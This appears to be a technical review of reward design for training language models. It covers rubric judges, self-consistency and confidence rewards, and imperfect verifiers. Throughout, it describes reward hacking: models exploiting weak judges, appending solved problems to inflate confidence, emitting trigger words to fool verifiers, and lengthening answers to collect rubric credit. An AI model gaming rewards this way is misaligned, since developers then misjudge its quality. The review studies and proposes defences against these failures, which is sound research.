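When a judge scores answers separately, it has to apply the same standard to thousands of them. In a comparison, it only has to decide which of two answers is better. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, therefore have the judge write new criteria for every pair of answers. A fixed set of guidelines, which they call a meta-rubric, tells it how to do this:

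1. The judge lists the important differences between the two answers.
2. It writes weighted criteria that address those differences.
3. For each criterion, it scores the first answer against the second, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better).
4. A program calculates the weighted average.

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 5 and clarity a weight of 3, and the first answer is slightly more accurate (+1) but much less clear (−2) than the second. The first answer's score is (5 × 1 + 3 × (−2)) / 8, or about −0.13, so the second answer wins narrowly. Programs separately check requirements such as word limits. In training, the system compares every answer in a group with one answer chosen at random, which takes far fewer comparisons than comparing every pair.

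The judge was more accurate when it compared answers. Across four tests of judging, the full system averaged 89.4%, compared with 86.1% when it scored answers separately. Seeing the answers before choosing the criteria also helped. On one of the tests, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 86.2% when the judge wrote its criteria from the question alone.

The evidence that training with comparisons produces a better generator is weaker. Jia and colleagues trained the same model with three rewards. Its average score across five benchmarks was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with separate rubric scores and 71.3 with comparisons. Nearly three quarters of the gain over the conventional reward model came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades writing. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the score fell from 82.2 to 81.2.

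This system depends on human preferences, even though it has no reference answers. The researchers refined the guidelines by keeping changes that improved agreement with people on about 2,000 pairs of answers. The original guidelines scored 85.4% on the same test where accuracy reached 90.7%.

New criteria can also cover things that the writer of a fixed rubric did not think of. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points if the answer mentions limewater turning milky. The score stays the same if the answer also adds something useful or makes a mistake. The method therefore compares pairs of answers during training and writes new criteria from their differences. According to the paper, it might pick up on a statement that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But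 sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that statement would reward a false claim. Criteria that a model adds during training therefore need checking as much as the answers do.

### Adding one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues' method, Rubric Curriculum RL, starts with a rubric of one criterion and adds another every 100 training steps. For short fiction, the first of 13 criteria is whether the story follows the prompt, and the last is originality. The judge is a frozen copy of the original model, so the method needs neither a stronger model nor human ratings.

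For each prompt, the model writes eight stories. The judge compares every pair on each active criterion, and a story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats. The newest criterion has half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. At step 250, for example, three criteria are active, with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A story that beats six of the seven others on following the prompt, four on plot and two on character gets:

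1/4 × 6/7 + 1/4 × 4/7 + 1/2 × 2/7 = 0.5

The average reward in a group is always 0.5, because one story's win is another's loss. A model therefore can't raise its average reward by learning a trick that works equally well in every story. But the method requires 364 comparisons per prompt once all 13 criteria are active.

Motwani and colleagues chose to add a criterion after 100 steps, based on earlier training runs. When they trained models on a single criterion, performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion at that point changes the target before further training on the old one makes the stories worse.

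They tested the schedule and the comparisons separately, using Qwen3-4B. The first column of results shows how often GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories over the original model's. The other columns show the improvement in HealthBench scores, first on the full test and then on a part whose criteria several physicians had confirmed.

| Training reward | Fiction win rate | HealthBench gain | Gain on confirmed criteria |
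|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Growing rubric, separate scores | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Growing rubric, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Most of the improvement came from comparisons in fiction and from adding the criteria gradually in health. Motwani and colleagues attribute this difference to the criteria. A judge can tell fairly reliably whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, so comparison adds little, but scoring a story's plot consistently is much harder.

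The schedule's effect on fiction is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers ordered the criteria from basic to advanced, but three random orders did as well or better, with win rates from 73.9% to 81.0%. All the orders beat a fixed rubric with comparisons, which reached 69.6%, but win rates differed more between orders than between that rubric and the main result. Giving the newest criterion half the weight also made little difference, since equal weights reached 72.1%. The schedule's clearest benefit was that the model kept improving past 1,000 steps, while models trained on a fixed rubric with separate scores levelled off within a few hundred.

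People also preferred the trained model's stories, at the 70.5% rate already reported. Each of the three annotators judged 500 pairs, and all three agreed on 70.8% of them. They compared the trained model only with the original one, so only other models' judgements support the claim that it writes better than a model trained on a fixed rubric. Those judgements depend on the scoring method. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories to the original's in 59.2% of comparisons, but when it scored each story separately, the trained model's average was slightly lower, at 40.0 against 40.8.

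For HealthBench, Motwani and colleagues used 13 general criteria, such as factual correctness and recognising emergencies, and added one every 50 steps. On the full test, training on these criteria did slightly better than training on criteria specific to each question, which gained 13.5%. On the part with confirmed criteria, it did far better, 25.4% against 10.5%. Gunjal and colleagues had found general criteria inferior, but they used a short, fixed list. Motwani and colleagues drew their criteria partly from HealthBench's own rubrics, so their model learned from a summary of how the test is scored. A developer in a field without such rubrics would have to work out the general criteria first.

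### What a total hides

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious failure with easier points. Suppose two answers to the bicarbonate question both explain the partial correction. The first recommends 150 mEq but does not show the formula, while the second shows the formula but recommends 400 mEq. Both earn 9 of the 14 points, although only the first recommends the dose in the reference answer. As Yazdani, Souri and colleagues point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), very different patterns of success and failure can have the same total.

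*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this problem by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the average reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer satisfies all of it. If the dose, its explanation and the penalty form one group, the answer with the right dose gets 10/15, or 0.67, and the one with the wrong dose gets 5/15, or 0.33. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a stricter rule for questions about images: an answer that fails any essential criterion gets no reward. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a model extracts the value from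 the answer and a program checks it. Their model averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more on 15 benchmarks than one trained with ordinary RLVR. A drawback of strict rules is that every sampled answer to a hard question may fail an essential criterion. All the rewards are then zero, and GRPO again has nothing to learn from.

### Checking features and checking reasoning

Even a well-weighted rubric mostly checks whether an answer contains certain things. This works for a list of side effects or warning signs, but less well for judging whether an argument holds together, which depends on how its parts relate to one another. Gunjal and colleagues want each criterion to be something a judge can assess in isolation, without specialist knowledge. This makes marking more reliable but leaves little room for criteria about the argument as a whole.

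Rewarding visible signs of reasoning doesn't solve the problem. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* warns that a model can raise its score by showing more self-correction and rechecking without improving its answer.

A rubric can include criteria for whether the reasoning is sound. In *CriticGen* (2026), a model writes criteria for each answer that include consistency between steps and whether the conclusion follows from them. But the judge still has to find the step that fails, which is the hard part. DeepSeek's researchers had to train a verifier and a meta-verifier to do this for proofs, even though their scoring rule is only a few sentences long.

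The bicarbonate question shows how an answer can meet every criterion and still be badly reasoned. Suppose a model calculates 780 mEq, explains that rapid correction is dangerous, and says that doctors should therefore give half the amount first, which is 150 mEq. The answer uses the formula, recommends the right dose and justifies a partial correction, so it earns all 14 points even though half of 780 is 390, not 150.

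## Can a model's agreement with itself take the place of a verifier?

A rubric still needs someone to write the criteria and a judge to apply them. Some training methods need neither and calculate the reward from the model's own outputs, assuming that an answer is more likely to be right if the model gives it often or with confidence.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025), trains a model on the questions of a test without using their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and a program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. The reward is then:

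reward = 1 if the solution's answer is the most common one, and 0 otherwise

GRPO trains the model as if its most common answer to a question were the reference answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500, but fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%, on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Mistral-Nemo solved 0.8% of the AIME questions before training and none after.

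Researchers call this majority voting, although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other. If each solution independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 25 solutions is right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But the 60% has to hold for each question, not just on average, because voting doesn't help on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

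### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose that 40% of a model's solutions to a question are right, 45% share one wrong answer, and the other 15% are scattered over different wrong answers. A vote among 64 solutions picks the shared wrong answer about two thirds of the time, and a vote among 1,000 picks it 96% of the time, so taking more samples makes the mistake more likely. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of error from bad luck in sampling. Bad luck becomes exponentially rarer as the number of samples grows, but more samples don't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong, and in general nobody can detect that without outside supervision.

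When the wrong answer wins, its solutions get a reward of 1 and the right ones get 0. In a group with these proportions, GRPO gives each solution with the shared wrong answer an advantage of +1.11 and each right solution −0.90. If every update doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, its share grows from 45% to 62% after one update and 96% after five, by which point the share of right solutions has fallen from 40% to less than 3%. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the model ends up always giving its initial majority answer, provided that the same answer keeps winning and each update raises its share.

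A stricter vote can prevent some of these mistakes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when the consensus is strong. A rule that requires more than half the votes would usually skip the question in the example, but would still reward a wrong answer that 70% of solutions share. Encouraging the model to explore cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one either if the exploration treats all answers alike. Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that such exploration preserves the answers' order of probability. It can still keep the right answer among the samples, where a verifier could find it.

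Errors do less damage when they are scattered across many different answers. At the start of training on AIME, the most common answer was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. The most common answer accounted for just 16.6% of solutions, so most wrong solutions differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call these correct 0s "lucky hits" and consider them a main reason the method works on hard questions. But the 92% overstates how useful the rewards are, because when the most common answer is wrong, every solution that the reward makes more probable is wrong too.

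### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replace the vote with a measure of confidence. The reward, called self-certainty, is the average distance of the model's next-token probabilities from a uniform distribution U, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U, p)

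Here p is the model's distribution for the next token, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For a vocabulary of two tokens, the value is 0 for probabilities of 50% and 50%, 0.51 for 90% and 10%, and 1.61 for 99% and 1%. The formula does not involve the final answer.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with three different rewards. They then tested it on mathematics and on two sets of programming tasks, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval.

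| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Reference answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding the model's own confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding matches to reference answers in mathematics, and better in programming. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but much of that gain must have come from learning to write a readable answer, because it initially answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

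A model can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model for confidence, which they measured using a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training learned to raise its reward by appending a second, already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy collapsed at around step 100. The collapse did not occur when they measured confidence using the model in training instead.

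### Rewarding agreement between models

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use several models instead of one. The models respond to a question in turn, each after reading the earlier responses, and the last response serves as the group's answer. Each earlier response gets a score for how well it predicts that answer:

score = log P(final response | question and own response) − log P(final response | question)

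The model that wrote the response supplies both probabilities. The score is log 6, or 1.79, if its response makes the final response six times as likely, and 0 if it makes no difference.

A high score makes the training update smaller, unlike an ordinary reward. Each model trains to imitate its own response, with a weight of 1 / (1 + e^(score/3)). The weight is 0.36 for the response that makes the final response six times as likely, 0.50 for one that makes no difference, and 0.68 for one that makes it a tenth as likely. Feng and colleagues reason that a model that already agrees with the group has less to learn. But imitating a response makes it more probable, so the weights favour the responses that fit the group least. If training does move models towards the group, it is probably because they imitate responses they wrote after reading the other models' responses.

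Across three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by only 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems with numerical answers, and the improvement levelled off over five passes through the data. The method did better than training on 500 problems with known answers, but the comparison is uneven because the peer-trained models were trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, while the others were trained on different problems.

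### Collapse under longer training

A model rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers can earn a perfect reward without doing any mathematics, by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed almost this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems. At first, the model's accuracy on other problems rose as fast as it did when training with reference answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by an answer that hardly depended on the question.

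He, Zuo and colleagues tested whether better settings or a different reward would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with the majority reward and four measures of confidence, tuning the settings for each. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five rewards. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every additional token lowers that probability. Two rewards based on average uncertainty per token led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Accuracy fell most slowly with the majority reward and self-certainty, but even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

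Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 questions caused no collapse, while training on 512 or more did. This may explain why Test-Time Reinforcement Learning was stable on AIME, which has only 30 questions. On larger sets, developers can stop training at the peak. The training itself needs no reference answers, but Shafayat and colleagues use a small set of questions that have them to identify the peak.

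### Gains from random rewards

An improvement in accuracy does not prove that the reward contained useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH500, and trained it with five rewards, some of them deliberately useless.

| Reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Reference answers | 29.1 |
| Most common answer, fixed before training | 27.1 |
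| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random, 1 for half of all solutions | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A random reward thus produced about three quarters of the gain from reference answers. Llama and OLMo models, from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, gained little or got worse with random rewards. The researchers also found that Test-Time Reinforcement Learning often failed to improve these models. Zuo and colleagues had reported that it raised a Llama model's MATH500 score from 48.6% to 63.7%, so the result seems to depend on the set-up as well as the model.

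One explanation is that training amplifies a useful habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Random rewards raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute this increase to GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, which they find favours whatever the model already does often. But the habit cannot be the whole explanation. If both success rates stayed the same, writing code in every solution would raise accuracy only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points.

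Memorization may account for some of the remaining gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 question. According to figures that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On a newly created set of calculations, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

But memorised test questions cannot explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, using saved versions of an OLMo model from different stages of its original training. The rewards did little for the early versions but sometimes greatly improved the later ones. One experiment also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised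 accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Neither the rewards nor the questions could have taught the model any arithmetic, so training must have made an existing ability easier to use.

The best runs make the effect look larger than it is. When Mao and colleagues trained a later version 16 times on the same solutions with random rewards, one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Picking out the successful run also requires reference answers.

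A study that claims to train a model without labels therefore needs a comparison with random rewards, models from several families, and questions written after the models' training data was collected. It should report the average of several runs. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that the trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt. The prompt's format also matters. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that changing the format can substantially change the starting accuracy of Qwen's mathematics models.

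### What would count as agreement between two essays?

Voting works for short answers because a program can tell that two solutions both end in 204. Two essays almost never match, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore. One existing method, which He, Zuo and colleagues describe, groups responses by meaning:

reward = number of responses with the same meaning / total number of responses

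Scoring an answer by the share of samples that agree with it is reasonable for a factual question, where "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as the same answer. Suppose instead that a model writes eight essays on whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, and six conclude that it should. If essays agree when they share a conclusion, all six score 0.75, however good or bad their arguments. If they must also share their main arguments, an essay with a convincing argument that no other essay makes scores only 0.125.

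Voting has the same problem with research plans. If nine of ten plans for testing a sleeping pill omit a placebo group, the tenth is the best, but a vote on the design would penalise it for including one. A vote on the hypothesis would not distinguish it from the others. A model would also have to judge whether two differently worded plans describe the same experiment, and these methods are meant to avoid needing such a judge.

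Confidence and peer prediction require no matching, so developers can calculate them for any text. But both depend on the probability of particular words, and an essay full of stock phrases is easier to predict than an original one. There is little evidence outside mathematics and programming. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with self-certainty, then tested it on AlpacaEval, which covers general instructions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Its win rate rose from 3.7% to 7.1%, compared with 6.9% after training with reference answers. This suggests that the model became better at following instructions, but not that confidence can identify a good essay.

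### Does agreement add information?

The evidence mostly suggests that agreement brings out what a model can already do. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. In another experiment, they chose 32 problems on which nearly every majority vote was wrong. Training on these votes still improved the model's accuracy on AIME and AMC, another mathematics competition, so the gain could not have come from correct labels.

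In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B initially solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH500 problems but 36.3% of those of middle difficulty. If the model were limited mainly by its mathematical ability, it should have done best on the easiest problems. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its responses to them were 73% shorter. It had probably known how to solve many of these problems but failed to present a clear answer.

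Training on majority votes can do more than teach a model to repeat them. The strongest evidence is that, on AMC, the average accuracy of single solutions after training was over 20 points higher than the accuracy of the original model's majority vote. Habits learned on one question can help on another, and better solutions then produce better votes. This can extend what a model does reliably, but the votes still contain no outside evidence about which answers are right. Different models can supply one another with knowledge that each lacks, though the small gains from peer prediction are weak evidence that this happens in training. Agreement among models, like the consistency that ACCoRD measures, can also come from shared errors.

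Checking an answer against the question can provide evidence that a model's agreement with itself does not. He, Zuo and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that checked its own expressions became more accurate than one rewarded for confidence. Its checks became less reliable at around step 200, as it began to exploit them, but then recovered. The puzzle states the target, so the model could calculate whether an expression reached it, regardless of how often or how confidently it had written that expression.

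## What happens when a generator is trained against an imperfect verifier?

The type of mistakes a verifier makes affects training more than their number does. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many outputs, so they mostly slow training. Systematic mistakes can ruin it, because they recur on outputs of a particular kind and a generator can earn more reward by producing more of that kind.

### Random errors weaken the signal

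Suppose a verifier accepts right outputs with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, regardless of anything else about them. If the generator's output is right with probability p, then:

expected reward = ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

A verifier gives a reward of 1 to a right output with probability a and to a wrong output with probability b, and otherwise gives 0. If p is the share of outputs that are right, the average reward rises with p as long as a is greater than b, so training still favours right outputs. The verifier's errors only shrink the difference in expected reward between a right and a wrong output from 1 to a − b. If a is 90%, b is 20% and p is 30%, the average reward is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.41, and the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.49. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so the advantages of right and wrong outputs differ on average by 0.7 / 0.49,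 or about 1.4. With a perfect verifier, they would differ by about 2.2.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model this effect over a whole training run. In their model, wrong outputs eventually die out if a is greater than b, and errors affect only how long this takes. If a equals b, accuracy drifts without direction, and if a is smaller than b, right outputs die out. They also trained a small model to write Python programs with artificial errors in the reward, and its accuracy rose or fell as the formula predicts.

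A verifier can therefore be less accurate when it is used for training than when it is used for filtering. In the earlier example, only 2% of the 1,000 candidates were right, and most of those the verifier accepted were wrong. Training on its verdicts would still move the generator toward right outputs, but slowly, because 72% of groups of 16 outputs would contain no right output to reinforce.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how random verifier errors affect training. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP and tested it on 90 others. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is essentially the share that the program passes. In the main experiment, they used a fixed probability to decide whether to reverse all the test results for a problem's whole group of outputs, redrawing each time the problem came up. The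 score on the test problems was 0.890 with exact rewards. It fell by less than 1 point at error rates up to 20%, by 1.4 points at 25% and by 2.0 at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than some of these differences, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

Verifier errors that reverse the results for a whole group of outputs are relatively mild. They change the sign of every advantage in the group, so an error rate of 20% leaves 60% of the average signal, and a rate of 30% leaves 40%. Errors that affect outputs separately also change how the outputs rank within the group. At an error rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.891 when they reversed whole groups, 0.864 when they reversed single outputs, and 0.854 when they reversed single test results. On multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, the best accuracy was about 60% at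 error rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, with one run at each rate.

In another experiment, a model that predicted whether each test would pass replaced the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for exact tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. The paper's title is stronger than its text, which includes no claim that training tolerates persistent errors.

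### Systematic errors change what training favours

Suppose 30% of a generator's outputs are right, 60% contain ordinary errors, and 10% take a shortcut, such as calling the hardest step of a proof obvious. The verifier accepts 90% of the right outputs, 10% of those with ordinary errors, and all of the shortcuts. It accepts only 23% of both kinds of wrong output together, so a (90%) is still far greater than b (23%).

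In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind by e^(acceptance rate), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Rounds | Right | Ordinary errors | Shortcuts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 63% | 2% | 35% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 52% | less than 0.1% | 48% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0.97 |
| 40 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.99 |

Accuracy doubles at first because the ordinary errors disappear. After that, the generator can raise its reward only by replacing right outputs with shortcuts. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would not notice accuracy falling. If the verifier had accepted every kind of wrong output at the same 23% rate, nearly all outputs would have been right after 40 rounds. If it had accepted shortcuts exactly as often as right outputs, accuracy would have levelled off at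 75%.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used deliberately flawed verifiers to train two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. One flawed verifier accepted correct answers but also any output containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it, but their arithmetic was still mostly sound, and accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", they wrote code-like text with an invented result, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

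The verifier's error rate before training did not predict the outcome. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. Accepting answers on only one side reduced false acceptances but made the results worse, probably because it taught the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently. For verifiers that accepted particular phrases, the outcome depended mainly on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it tended to accompany right answers.

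Systematic false rejections were less harmful. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

Even systematic false acceptances do not always cause measurable harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two rewards for the same programming problems. One used MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, which accept the same wrong programs every time. The other used about 105 additional tests per problem. Nearly half of the 2,821 programs that only the original tests accepted were wrong. Yet after 400 training steps, the model trained with the larger test set was only 0.2 percentage points ahead on new problems, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely.

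The share of these falsely accepted programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. This is consistent with the simple model above. A wrong program that passes every test earns the same reward as a right one, so the reward does not favor the wrong one. Zhang used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training could lead to more exploitation.

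### A weak judge and a strong one

Rubrics give a generator many opportunities to exploit the judge, because the judge scores each criterion separately. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B with rubrics on medical and scientific questions. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with a reference panel on about 92% of criteria. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked answers only for evaluation.

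Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria the judge had just begun giving credit for and calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These are shares of new credit, so they do not mean that 65% of the total reward was false. They could also rise because the generator had already met the criteria within its ability. But other measures confirm that training with the weak judge stopped helping. The panel's average score for the medical answers rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250 and then fell to 36.0%, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. On HealthBench, the same model peaked at 29.3% and fell to 27.7%, while the model trained with the strong judge finished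 at 31.6%. Generators with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 false credits into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the judge did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a criterion with several requirements | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and the reason for it, but the answer gives only the dose |
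| Treated something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning about pregnancy, but the answer only suggests seeing a doctor |
| Matched the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion says that a drug lowers potassium, but the answer says it affects blood salts |

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions, so using a stronger judge greatly reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Putting each requirement in its own criterion should also help with the first kind of error.

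### Deciding when to stop

If accuracy rises before it falls, a developer can keep the version from the peak, but first has to find it. Marking every version with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that uses only the generator. They show the generator the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable those answers are with and without the rubric in the prompt:

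self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the gap approaches zero, the generator's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric.

In all four main training runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it was closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no sign that training with the weak judge should stop. However, the gap cannot reveal a bad rubric, because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy that rubric.

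### When the rubric itself is the weakness

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the original model to the medical generator trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model 1.1 points higher for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 2.9 lower for conciseness and 1.0 lower overall.

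The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and less than 9% covered things it should avoid. A longer answer can meet more of the criteria for what to contain, and little in the reward discourages the false claims it adds. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the original model's.

The judges' instructions may have made the contrast look larger than it is. Judges without the rubric had to score conciseness separately and were told to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. No people compared the answers. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating was only 0.2 points lower than the original's.

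A stronger judge reduced this problem too. In medicine, the overall rating fell less than half as much as with the weak judge, and in science about a fifth as much. Adding more penalties is another plausible remedy. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing penalties did not affect HealthBench scores, but those scores also come from rubrics, so they may not reflect this kind of decline.

### Checking the verifier against real results

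Occasional exact checks can limit the damage from a flawed verifier. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with an exact one at every tenth step, which mostly rescued the runs in which accuracy had levelled off. The run that collapsed needed an exact check at every second step.

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used real results to update the verifier. When they trained a generator against a fixed reward model, the reward rose while the generator's performance, measured by running its code, fell by 90%. When they kept refitting the reward model to a small stream of real results, performance ended six times as high as with the fixed one. Refitting it to the same number of labels from a model judge did not work as well. The experiments were small, but they suggest that fresh labels are most useful when they come from outside the models.

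### Learning only from rejections

A failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a passed test doesn't prove that it is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this asymmetry in outputs from two Qwen3 models.

| Verifier | Rejected outputs that were wrong | Accepted outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs that it rejected |
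|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests for programs | 100% | 20–67% | 82–91% |
| Partial checks of logic puzzles | 100% | 73–78% | 35–56% |
| The model itself, for mathematics | 96–97% | 44–46% | 9–13% |

Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) makes rejected outputs less probable and never directly reinforces accepted ones. Because a rejection does not indicate what the generator should write instead, NOPO multiplies each update by the share of the group of outputs that the verifier accepted. If 4 of 16 outputs pass, the weight is 0.25. If none pass, there is no update, because the group contains no sign of a better alternative. The penalty also fades once a rejected output is less probable than in a reference copy of the model.

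The table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved a problem from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, in at least one of its attempts.

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO is much better for a single answer. NOPO preserves more variety, which could help a loop that samples many candidates. But in these figures, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. A user who has only the public tests would still have to find the right program among the wrong ones that also pass.

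The gains were smallest in mathematics, where the model checked its own answers and missed most of the wrong ones. With 16 attempts, NOPO raised the smaller model's score from 73.8% to 75.3%. For the larger model, GRPO did slightly better than NOPO (77.0% against 76.5%). This setup is the closest to a field without tests or reference answers, so the evidence that NOPO would help in such a field is weak.

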